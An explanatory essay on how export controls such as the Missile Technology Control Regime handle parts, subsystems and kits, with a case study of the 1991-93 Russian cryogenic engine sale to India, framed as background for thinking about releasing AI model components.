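# Export controls on parts, subsystems and kits, and what they suggest for releasing AI model components

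## Why export controls reach parts as well as finished goods

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use items, meaning items with both civil and military uses. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes aluminium alloys, bearings and lasers among its examples. EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

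Many of these items are parts of something else. If the law covered only finished missiles, a seller could ship a missile in pieces for the buyer to assemble. Controlling every part would restrict much of the ordinary trade in engineering goods, because missiles contain valves, bearings and wiring that civil machines also need. Governments have settled on rules between these extremes, and most hard cases are about when a part matters enough to need a licence.

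A rocket that carries scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere illustrates the terms. The assembled rocket, ready for launch, is a complete system. A single stage, or the guidance set that steers the rocket, is a complete subsystem, which is a major working section that an export control list may control separately. A valve inside the engine is a component, a smaller piece that is useful only as part of a larger item. If a supplier sends all the pieces, in one crate or in several shipments over a year, and the buyer can build the rocket from them, the pieces are a kit.

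### List entries and licences

A control list sets out the goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence. A typical entry has a code, a description and one or more technical limits. Entry 1C116 in the EU's dual-use list, for example, covers maraging steel, a very strong nickel steel that rocket makers use for motor cases. It applies only to steel above a stated strength and in certain shapes. In the code, the 1 stands for the category of special materials, and the C for materials rather than equipment, software or technology. A number from 100 to 199 marks an entry from the Missile Technology Control Regime.

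A firm that sells such steel has to check its product against the entry and needs a licence if the product matches, even if the customer is harmless. The recitals to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) extend control to goods in transit through the EU and to deliveries that an EU broker arranges to other countries.

A licence is the government's permission for an export. In the UK, the applicant states who will use the goods and for what, and supplies enough technical detail for officials to tell whether the list covers them. The trade department decides after the foreign and defence ministries advise on matters such as the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. The UK Government received 14,849 applications for standard individual licences in 2025. It also offers open general licences, which let registered exporters ship certain goods to certain countries without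 applying each time.

For most goods, officials judge each export application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they start out expecting to refuse, and the applicant needs an unusually good case to change their minds. The presumption is a policy and not a ban, so a government can loosen it. President Biden did so in January 2025, in a memorandum that told US agencies to be more flexible about exports of some large missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls. *New guidance for missile technology exports*, from the US trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the change.

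### The regimes behind the lists

Most EU controls begin in one of four international groups, known as regimes. The European Commission named them in a July 2026 report as the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The members of each regime agree on a list and guidelines rather than a treaty, and each government then writes the list into its own law.

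The model for this way of working was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty either. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods, and any member could veto another's request to exempt a particular sale. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

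The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries announced on 16 April 1987, aims to control missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its best-known threshold is a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. Category I of its control list covers complete rockets and drones above that threshold, along with their major subsystems, and exports of these face a strong presumption of denial. Category II covers smaller parts, propellants and materials, which governments judge case by case. The latest edition of the list appears to be the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex*, dated 14 March 2024. The regime has 35 members, including Russia and, since 2016, India. China is not a member but has agreed to apply the guidelines, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a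 US non-profit organisation. The regime has no enforcement body, though the United States backs it with a sanctions law. The members held no plenary meeting in 2025 because they could not agree on a chair.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has covered conventional arms and related dual-use goods since 1996. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, says it began with 33 states and now has 42, still including Russia. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes the members' duties as similar to those of the old CoCom countries, but no member can veto another's sale. Changes to the control lists need consensus. The lists in use in late 2026, published on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, are those that members agreed in December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members also removed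 certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have any military significance.

### How a regime's decision becomes law

The maraging steel entry shows how a change agreed by the missile regime reaches the EU's control list, and how long that can take. In March 2024 the regime's members made a single change to their annex, in a technical note on iron alloys. The matching EU note described the carbon content of maraging steel only as "very low", which gave exporters no figure to go by. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records the new limit of 0.03% by weight. The Commission adopted that update in September 2025, about eighteen months after the regime's decision.

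Wassenaar's decisions of December 2025 took almost a year to come into force in the EU. The Commission announced its new list on 14 September 2026, and the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The list took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a maker of customs software. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) gave advance warning of similar changes. An updated text, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), set 1 December as their start date. Until all members have adopted the changes, a part can need a licence in one country but not in another.

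Control lists also differ between countries because Wassenaar updates require consensus. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that Russia has vetoed updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some updates must still pass, since the UK Government counts 40 proposals that won consensus at the December 2025 meeting. But several European states have written their own national lists, and the EU's 2025 list includes items that Wassenaar members had failed to agree on. New entries that year included quantum computers and the cryogenic cooling systems that some of them need.

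### Four ways around a list of finished goods

Suppose a country's export control list had just one missile entry, for rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A buyer could get such a rocket in four ways without anyone exporting a listed item.

The simplest way around a control on finished rockets is for the seller to ship the rocket in pieces. The seller can send the stages one month and the guidance set another, so that no crate contains a complete rocket. The buyer then needs a workshop, some tools and instructions to assemble it. A government can respond by listing the main subsystems separately, or by treating a full set of pieces as a finished rocket. Under the second approach, officials must decide how complete the set has to be. A set missing only the fins is still nearly a complete rocket, and a customs officer may see only one of the crates.

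A seller can also offer a finished product that falls just under the limit but contains a part that can do more. A rocket with a range of 280 kilometres would fall outside the entry, but if its motor is strong enough for a much larger rocket, the buyer can take the motor out and build one. Sometimes the buyer doesn't even need to remove the motor, because the same rocket will fly further with a lighter load. An entry based only on the finished product's advertised performance does not cover either possibility.

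A buyer can get around export controls by buying parts from several sellers, even when every seller is honest. One firm supplies a motor, another a gyroscope and a third some tanks, each from a different country. None of them has sold anything resembling a missile, and each government sees only the licence applications made to it. The missile regime's members tell one another about exports they have refused, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot just go to the next. This helps only if a member has already refused the buyer, and it does not bind sellers outside the regime.

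The last way is to put a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product. A gyroscope good enough for a missile might sit in a civil navigation instrument that is not on any control list. If controls stopped applying once the gyroscope was installed, exporters could ship any controlled part without a licence by putting it in an uncontrolled product. But an airliner could need a licence because of one small sensor if controls applied to every part regardless of the product it was in. Countries therefore need some test of how much the part matters to the product, and they have chosen different ones.

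Control lists can close part of each gap by naming pieces. The Missile Technology Control Regime's handbook (MTCR, 2017) has separate items for complete delivery systems, complete subsystems and propulsion components. For pieces too numerous to name, many entries add the words "specially designed", which tie a part to the controlled item it serves. Ordinary parts that a missile maker could buy from a catalogue stay off the lists.

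### Catch-all controls

For those parts governments rely on catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or its buyer. EU law has three main triggers, and any of them can apply to something as ordinary as a bearing. The item may be meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for the missiles that deliver them. It may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes building it into a weapon. Or it may be a spare part for military goods that were exported without permission.

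The duty begins when the authorities tell the exporter about such a use, or when the exporter already knows of it. In some countries, suspicion is also enough. In the Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium, an exporter needs authorisation if there are grounds to suspect that the items "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part," for one of these uses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). British law has a similar rule for weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 the UK also widened its military catch-all to cover police and security forces in embargoed countries. In a review that ended in 2025, the UK government called its own system as a whole agile and effective, but it also wanted better guidance for the exporters whom the wider rule affects most.

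A catch-all control applies only if the authorities or the exporter have some idea where the goods are going, and a buyer can hide this from both by using a front company with a believable civil business. Listed items need a licence whatever the buyer claims, which is one reason governments still list parts by name.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI developer may decide that a general model, one that can handle many kinds of task, is too dangerous to publish, and still publish pieces of it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a model is open-weight when anyone may download them. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into numbers that another network can process. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what an existing model does and is useless without it. An expert module is one of several parallel sections inside some models,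 only a few of which run on any given piece of input. A connecting layer, often small and quick to train, converts one component's output into a form that another can take in. Somebody could train a connecting layer to join one developer's image encoder to another's language model, producing a model that interprets pictures even though neither developer had released one.

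## The Missile Technology Control Regime: subsystems controlled as strictly as missiles

The missile regime works through two documents, an annex that serves as its control list and guidelines that set out how a government should decide on each application. The regime issues no licences, and its members change the documents only by consensus, according to the MTCR (2017) handbook. The EU's 2025 control list is still based on the March 2024 edition of the annex, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*.

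The annex has 20 numbered items, three of them empty. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, and the others are Category II. Within each item, letters mark equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E), so entry 2.D.3 is software in Item 2. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, make or use a product.

### Complete systems

Item 1 covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whatever their purpose. Space launchers and scientific rockets are in the same entry as ballistic missiles, and target and reconnaissance drones are in the same entry as cruise missiles. According to the MTCR website, the technology in a space launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile.

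The two figures come from a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983. Speier, who had recently left the department, gave a first-hand account of the negotiations in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints his explanation of the numbers. A staff member at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a country of concern was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the missile range on the map of Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. It also chose an accuracy of 10 kilometres, because a 20-kiloton weapon aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage if it missed by more.

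The working group suggested prohibiting exports of complete missiles, complete missile factories and "possibly major subsystems". A country that wanted missiles would then have to build them from smaller pieces, which the group thought would be difficult. Trade in subsystems was already a concern, because Iraq had tried to acquire rocket stages from Italy in 1979.

A seller cannot avoid Item 1 by advertising a modest range. The MTCR annex defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks, regardless of limits imposed by the operator or radio link. For a drone, this is the one-way distance at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. Payload is all the mass the vehicle can carry that is not used to keep it flying.

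Governments must also consider whether a buyer could trade range against payload. A rocket offered for sale as carrying 350 kilograms for 450 kilometres belongs in Item 1 if it could also carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The annex contains no formula for this, so officials must work it out for each design. Rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres but cannot carry 500 kilograms that far are in Item 19, which is Category II. So are some drones with spraying tanks of more than 20 litres, whatever their range.

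### The six subsystems in the top tier

Item 2 places six kinds of complete subsystem in Category I if they can be used in an Item 1 rocket or drone. Most have an exception for some less worrying use.

| Subsystem | What Item 2 covers | What a government may treat as Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stages | Any single stage usable in an Item 1 system | Nothing |
| Re-entry vehicles | The section that carries a payload back down through the atmosphere, and its heat shields, heat sinks and electronics | Those designed for payloads other than weapons |
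| Rocket motors and engines | Those with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Liquid-fuel satellite engines with a thrust of 1 kilonewton or less |
| Guidance sets | Those accurate to within 3.33% of the range | Those designed for manned aircraft or for missiles with a range under 300 kilometres |
| Thrust vector control | Equipment that steers a rocket by turning its exhaust | Equipment designed for rockets outside Item 1 |
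| Warhead mechanisms | Devices for safing, arming, fuzing and firing | Devices designed for systems outside Item 1 |

The accuracy figure for guidance sets matches the working group's 10 kilometres, which is 3.33% of 300 kilometres. It is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the payloads would land. To count as a guidance set, a device must also work out the vehicle's position and speed and send commands to the flight controls to correct its course. A navigation unit that only measures position is in Item 9, Category II.

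The exporting government may use an exception only if it attaches end-use statements and quantity limits that suit the excepted use. In an end-use statement, the buyer declares what the goods are for. An air force with 20 aircraft could buy guidance sets for them under the exception, but an order for 300 sets would not suit that use. The annex requires end-use statements but no quantity limits for the software that runs these subsystems, presumably because a buyer can copy a program.

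The rules are looser one level further down. Motor cases, nozzles, combustion chambers and stage-separation mechanisms are in Item 3, Category II. Governments apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of a finished solid-fuel motor, but they judge exports of an empty case and a nozzle for the same motor on their merits. This follows the 1983 plan, which left buyers with the harder job of assembling the smaller pieces.

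### Classifying a rocket motor

The limit for motors is a figure for total impulse, which measures how hard a motor pushes and for how long. If the thrust is steady, total impulse is thrust multiplied by burn time:

*I = F × t*

If the thrust varies, an engineer adds it up over the whole burn. Thrust in newtons multiplied by time in seconds gives newton-seconds.

A solid-fuel motor that produces 50 kilonewtons of thrust for 22 seconds has a total impulse of 50,000 × 22 = 1,100,000 newton-seconds. That is the minimum for Item 2, so the motor is in Category I if it is usable in an Item 1 rocket. At 40 kilonewtons for the same 22 seconds, the total impulse is 880,000 newton-seconds. That puts the motor in Category II, because Item 20 covers motors from 841,000 up to just under 1.1 million newton-seconds. At 38 kilonewtons, the total is 836,000 and neither item applies, though a catch-all control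 still could.

These limits apply to each motor separately. Two of the 40-kilonewton motors have a combined total impulse of 1.76 million newton-seconds, but they are still two Category II items. An official who suspects that the buyer will strap them together has to address that in the case-by-case review.

Item 2 sets no minimum impulse for a complete stage, so a stage built around the 40-kilonewton motor would be in Category I if it were usable in an Item 1 rocket, even though the motor alone is not in Category I.

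A liquid-fuel engine runs for as long as its tanks can feed it, so the annex applies the same limit of 1.1 million newton-seconds to the whole propulsion system, tanks included. An engine designed for a system that reaches this limit is in Category I even if the seller ships it without tanks.

### Factories and integration software

The MTCR controls exports of missile factories more strictly than exports of missiles. Its *Guidelines for Transfer* allow a government to approve a Category I export on "rare occasions", but "until further notice" it may not approve the export of a production facility for Category I goods. Van Diepen, a former US nonproliferation official, describes this as the regime's only absolute prohibition in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*. According to CSIS, the rule exists because exporting a factory helps to create a new supplier.

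The ban covers only production facilities, which the annex defines as sets of tools and special software integrated into an installation. A single tool for making guidance sets is "production equipment", which is in Category I but not under the ban. The facility must also be "specially designed" for Category I goods, a phrase the annex defines narrowly. A general engineering works that could make missile bodies along with other products would probably fall outside the ban.

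Software alone can be in Category I. Entry 1.D.2 covers programs "specially designed or modified" to make two or more subsystems of an Item 1 rocket or drone work together. A buyer might have a working engine, guidance set and separation mechanism, and still need a program that shuts down the engine and releases the stage at the right moment. This integration software faces the same presumption of denial as a complete missile.

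The entry also covers software for turning manned aircraft into drones, if the converted aircraft would meet the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds. This includes programs that connect the conversion equipment to the aircraft's systems and programs that fly the aircraft without a pilot. The flight-control hardware for the same conversion is in Item 10, Category II. Someone buying a conversion kit could therefore face a stricter rule for the software than for the valves and flight controls.

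Some integration software is in the lower tier, Category II, including software that coordinates subsystems in the smaller rockets and drones of Item 19 and software that combines the sensors in a navigation system. Item 16 controls certain specialised computers for missile design only if the seller supplies them with listed modelling or design software.

### Three tests for a part

The annex defines three phrases that tie a part to a missile.

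"Specially designed" is the narrowest term. It covers a part only if development gave that part unique properties that set it apart for a particular purpose. Equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it "has no other function or use". A machine is specially designed to make one type of component only if it cannot make other types. US law defines the phrase differently.

A part is "designed or modified" for a missile if development or later changes have made it fit for that use, even if it has other uses too. The annex's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also handle corrosive fluids other than propellants.

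"Usable in" is the broadest test, and its variants include "usable for" and "capable of". A part meets it by being suitable, even if its maker never intended it for a missile. In the annex's example, any memory circuit built to a military specification would be "capable of" working in a guidance system.

For example, a pump designed for a missile is not "specially designed" for it if a chemical plant could also use the pump, but it still meets the other two tests. A pump designed for a chemical plant that happens to suit a missile meets only the "usable in" test.

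| Test | Examples of entries that use it |
|---|---|
| Specially designed | Category I production facilities (1.B.1 and 2.B.1), liquid propellant tanks (3.A.8), electrical connectors between rocket stages (11.A.5), design software (16.D.1) |
| Designed or modified | Flight control systems (10.A.1), radar (11.A.1), launching equipment (12.A.1), rugged computers (13.A.1) |
| Usable in | The six subsystems (2.A.1), motor cases and nozzles (3.A.3), maraging steel (6.C.8), gyroscopes (9.A.4), rocket test stands (15.B.3) |

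The broadest test applies to the subsystems in Item 2, so a rocket stage is controlled even if a firm built it for a civil space launcher. For smaller parts, the same test would cover many ordinary goods, so the annex often adds a technical limit. The entry for gyroscopes, for example, covers only those that drift by less than half a degree an hour.

Some entries combine tests. The entry for ramjets, a type of jet engine, covers engines "usable in" listed missiles but only the "specially designed" components of those engines, so an ordinary bolt in the engine is not covered. Many software entries use "specially designed or modified". A program is "modified" if someone has deliberately changed it to suit a purpose, even if it still suits other purposes. A general autopilot program that an engineer had adapted to coordinate a missile's subsystems would fall under the integration entry.

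### A Category I part inside a larger system

A system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, except when the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". This rule covers a rocket with a range of 280 kilometres and an oversized motor, which would otherwise fall outside Category I. If the motor delivers 1.2 million newton-seconds and is usable in an Item 1 missile, it is in Category I, and so is the whole rocket.

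The exception is hard to satisfy if its words are given their ordinary meaning. Even if a manufacturer built the motor in so firmly that nobody could remove it intact, the rocket would stay in Category I if the buyer could study the motor and copy it. The annex does not specify how difficult removal or copying has to be, which leaves national officials considerable discretion.

The rules for Category II parts are more lenient. Notes in the annex allow exporters to sell listed navigation equipment as part of a manned aircraft, satellite, land vehicle, ship or geophysical survey equipment. Similar notes cover flight controls and computers in manned aircraft and satellites. The notes also allow spares, but only in quantities suitable for replacement, so a buyer cannot order a hundred gyroscopes for one aeroplane.

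One entry for materials works more like the Category I rule. For certain metal powders that contain several grain sizes, the whole mixture is controlled if any of those sizes is controlled. Otherwise an exporter could avoid the limit by adding coarser powder, which the buyer might sieve out.

### Published software and technology

The annex does not control technology that is "in the public domain", meaning available with no restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as a restriction. A paper on guidance methods in an ordinary journal is therefore exempt, but a design that a company shows only to selected partners is not. Basic scientific research is also exempt, but neither exemption applies to goods.

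The exemption is narrower for software. The annex exempts programs in the public domain and programs that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier, but a note limits the whole exemption to "general purpose, mass market" software. On a literal reading, a program that coordinates a missile's subsystems would remain controlled even after somebody had posted it publicly online. A published explanation of how to write the program would count as technology, and the note does not apply to technology.

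A licence to export an item also allows the exporter to give the same user the minimum technology needed to install, operate, maintain and repair it, but not the technology needed to make it. The exporter may supply the minimum software for the same purposes, without its source code, and later bug fixes that do not improve the item's performance.

### Promises from the buyer's government

Under the guidelines, governments should weigh several factors, including the recipient's missile and space programmes and how much the export could help them. If the item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the exporting government needs assurances from the receiving country's government. Both requirements apply to Category II parts as well as to complete missiles.

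The receiving government has to promise that the items will serve only the stated purpose, and that nobody will modify, replicate or pass them on without the exporting government's consent. The promise not to pass items on also covers "replicas" and "derivatives". This matters for parts because a country that receives one engine could copy it, keep the original where inspectors expect to find it, and sell the copies.

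For Category I exports, these promises must be binding undertakings between the two governments. The exporting government also takes responsibility for "all steps necessary" to ensure that the item is used only for its stated purpose. If a government judges that any listed part, whatever its tier, or any missile at all is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies.

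MTCR members tell one another when they refuse an export. They also follow a "no undercut" policy, which CSIS describes as an agreement to refuse an export if another member has already refused it.

### US policy on large drones

Large drones meet the limits in Item 1 even when nobody intends them to carry nuclear weapons. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, objected that advances since the 1980s had produced many useful drones that technically met these limits but posed no such threat.

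The United States first tried to persuade the other members to relax the controls on slower drones. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, traces the effort to a paper that American officials presented in 2017. A proposal in March 2018 would have moved drones below a certain speed to Category II, together with their parts and components. It would not have changed the rules on cruise missiles or complete production facilities. The 2024 annex still has no speed threshold for drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration acted alone and began treating selected drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Biden administration kept that policy.

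Biden's memorandum of January 2025 covers space launchers as well as drones. It allows case-by-case review of Category I goods, software and technology for the launchers of selected partners, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). That appears to include subsystems such as stages and engines. The memorandum took effect immediately, although officials had not released the full text when Breaking Defense (2025) reported on it.

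The memorandum still excludes complete factories able to produce a Category I system independently. Van Diepen thinks this reaffirms the regime's ban. But the White House wording is narrower than the annex. A plant that makes only large rocket motors is a Category I production facility under the annex, but it could not produce a whole missile. Still, the summary describes the policy as consistent with the guidelines, so the ban on such plants probably still applies.

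On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. It would judge each sale under the general US policy on conventional arms, which takes nonproliferation into account. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the department's statement that the regime "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy".

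The September decision did not change the annex, and CSIS notes that the new approach does not appear to extend to missiles. Rocket stages and large rocket motors therefore still face a presumption of denial, apart from any flexibility under the January memorandum. It is less clear how drone subsystems will be treated. Some guidance sets can be used in large drones, but the announced policy concerns requests to export unmanned aerial systems. If officials read it literally, a partner country could find it easier to buy a finished drone than to buy the same guidance set for a drone it is building itself.

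### Arguments over the looser rules

Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS brief, thinks the changes do not go far enough. He accepts that the regime helped to stop or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, but argues that missiles and drones are now so common that refusing to sell them mostly harms allies. He writes that the restrictions are why Ukraine was flying Turkish drones instead of American ones in February 2022. In his view, refusals also encouraged drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel, and gave China a chance to sell its own drones, which come without the conditions that the United States attaches. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a recorded discussion, he adds that treating drones like fighter aircraft would still leave plenty of controls on their sale and use.

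Van Diepen, writing about the January memorandum, expects other governments to claim the same national discretion and supply missile goods to their own friends, perhaps labeled as space technology. He also thinks it will be harder to oppose space rockets in Iran or North Korea if the United States helps selected partners build theirs.

Karako and Van Diepen both worry about foreign competitors, but for different reasons. Karako says refusing to sell finished drones led other countries to make their own. Van Diepen says helping other countries' missile, drone and space programmes will create competitors for American firms. Both could be right, because a country that buys a finished drone has less need to build one, whereas engines, guidance equipment and know-how help it start building its own. Van Diepen's concern is more relevant to subsystems. Karako would accept that risk, since he wants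 the United States to help allies such as Japan and Australia produce missiles themselves.

Experts also disagree about whether a buyer could turn a drone into a cruise missile or use its technology in one. Some have warned of this for at least 25 years. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, a US research organisation, played down the risk in reports in 2014 and 2018. The Service says it is unclear whether any country is buying drones for this purpose. It also cites Van Diepen's 2018 warning that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to relax them for conventionally armed missiles. Karako now proposes relaxing the rules on conventionally armed missiles for close allies.

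Dent and Rumley (2025), in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, welcome the September change because China has been selling drones to countries that the United States turned away. But they want clear rules on which drones the United States may sell and to whom, with strict conditions for buyers and oversight to protect the technology inside the drones.

### Changes in 2026

In 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its controls on civil drones twice. An interim rule of 20 January eased exports of some drones that can fly for 30 to 60 minutes. The rule also covered some drones with a 300-kilometre range and lighter payloads, and some with spraying equipment, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). These resemble the Category II drones in Item 19. Hogan Lovells' *BIS revises licensing requirements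 for commercial UAVs* (2026) explains that the relaxation for drones under missile controls applies only to exports to close partners and allies.

A final rule followed on 13 August. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, reports that the main US entry for civil drones had until then covered most models on the market. The rule raised the entry's flight-time threshold from 30 minutes to three hours. Drones that fly for less than three hours and have a range under 300 kilometres now generally face only the lighter US anti-terrorism controls. The missile regime's range limit still affects how other drones are controlled.

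In the August rule, the department also removed national security controls from certain specially designed drone parts, components and accessories. Its stated reason, in the rule's summary in the Federal Register (2026), was that they "do not provide any significant military or intelligence capabilities".

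## Russian rocket engines for India: selling a subsystem without its know-how

In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy two rocket stages from Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, and the technology to build more of them in India. The United States objected that supplying either the stages or the technology broke the missile regime's rules. After two years of pressure, Russia agreed to deliver finished stages but withhold the know-how. India then spent two decades learning to build the stage on its own.

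### The 1991 contract

The stages had cryogenic engines, which burn propellants that are liquid only at very low temperatures. Oxygen has to stay below −183°C and hydrogen below −253°C. An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, which makes it well suited to the top stage of a satellite launcher. ISRO wanted to put communications satellites of about two tonnes into high orbit. The simplest way was to replace the top two stages of the rocket it was already developing with a single cryogenic stage.

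The Indian magazine Frontline gives a detailed history of the deal. In the late 1980s ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop a cryogenic engine on its own, but only six with imported technology. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and the Indian finance ministry turned down a French offer of 10 billion rupees. Glavkosmos asked for 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million.

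Soviet engineers had designed the engine in the 1960s for a moon rocket that failed on all four of its launches, and according to The Hindu the engine had never flown. ISRO planned to use the Soviet stages first and then switch to identical ones made in India. At least one official, S. Chandrashekhar of ISRO's launch vehicle office, thought that the deal clearly violated the missile regime's rules and that Moscow would give in to American pressure. He later said nobody at ISRO would listen, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

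### Checking the engine against the annex

The annex's threshold for a Category I engine is a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds. ISRO's *GSLV-D1 / GSAT-1*, a web page on the first flight, lists a maximum thrust of 73.5 kilonewtons and a burn time of 720 seconds for the Russian stage:

*73,500 × 720 = 52,920,000 newton-seconds*

That is about 48 times the limit. The same page also gives the stage's propellant mass, 12,500 kilograms, and the impulse from each kilogram, 4,510 newton-seconds. Multiplying them gives 56.4 million newton-seconds, or 51 times the limit. Both results are approximate, because the first assumes maximum thrust throughout the burn and the second assumes that the engine uses all its propellant. No reasonable correction would bring the engine near the limit. The complete stage was in Category I regardless of its impulse.

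The engine also met the "usable in" test, because India was buying it for a space launcher. As written, the test did not require proof that the engine would fit a missile.

India had a better argument in the regime's guidelines. A clause reproduced in the MTCR handbook states that the guidelines are not meant to impede national space programmes. But the clause protects a programme only if it "could not contribute" to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, so the dispute was again about missiles.

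### The sanctions of May 1992

Neither Russia nor India belonged to the regime, so the United States relied on its own law. In November 1990, two months before ISRO signed the contract, it had introduced sanctions for foreign organisations that trade in missile technology against the regime's rules. On 11 May 1992 it announced two-year bans on American exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO that needed a licence, all imports from the two organisations, and US government contracts with them (State Department, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). The department offered to consider a waiver if they ended the deal.

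State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said the engines' purpose made no difference. "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes," he told reporters, according to *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992). He therefore thought the line had to depend on the technology.

### Whether a missile could use the engine

Russian and Indian officials maintained that the technology had only peaceful uses. A missile has to be ready to fire at short notice, but a crew cannot leave liquid hydrogen in its tanks for months. The Week's retrospective says no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. An article in The Space Review concludes that American opposition was geopolitical, and perhaps economic, since fear of missiles could not explain it.

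In a 1995 report on space cooperation with Russia, the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, accepted that cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare for launch and reported that observers disagreed about their value in weapons. But it was certain that some of the technology in the deal could help a country develop long-range ballistic missiles. It said the main American concern was this technology, not the sale of the engines. According to Frontline, for example, experience of joining rocket stages together is useful for long-range missiles.

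India and Russia had the stronger case on the engine itself, but the American case rested on what Indian engineers would learn from making it. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part. Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, told the Russian parliament that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States in the launch market, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He was defending an unpopular decision, though, so his remark is weak evidence of what the Americans wanted.

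### The settlement of 1993

Boris Yeltsin proposed the compromise at a summit in Vancouver on 4 April 1993. He told President Clinton that Russia could not go back completely on a Soviet contract, and that perhaps the most it could do was to "deliver the engines without delivering the technology". In return he wanted an agreement on space launches. *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993), a declassified White House document, records the exchange.

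The two sides left Vancouver with different understandings. In June the United States imposed sanctions on more Russian enterprises over the deal, but suspended them while talks continued. Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, postponed a visit to Washington that was to cover space cooperation. An American official told reporters that there would be no talks on space until Russia resolved the engine dispute, according to *Rocket Engine Sale Stalls Russian Premier's Visit* (Dybvik, 1993).

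When the presidents met again in Tokyo on 10 July, Clinton said he thought they had already agreed to end the deal. Yeltsin offered to send no technology until January if the United States held off on sanctions. According to the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993), he also complained that the American law was retroactive because Congress had passed it after the contract, but Frontline's dates show that the law came first.

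Russian negotiators went to Washington the following week and agreed that Russia would freeze the transfer and, from November, follow the missile regime's rules. *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines* (Scherr, 1993) reports that Lynn Davis, who led the American team, said India might still receive a few engines, which was "not something for the United States to have a strong view about". Fourteen months earlier, Boucher had said that the regime forbade the sale of the engines whatever their use.

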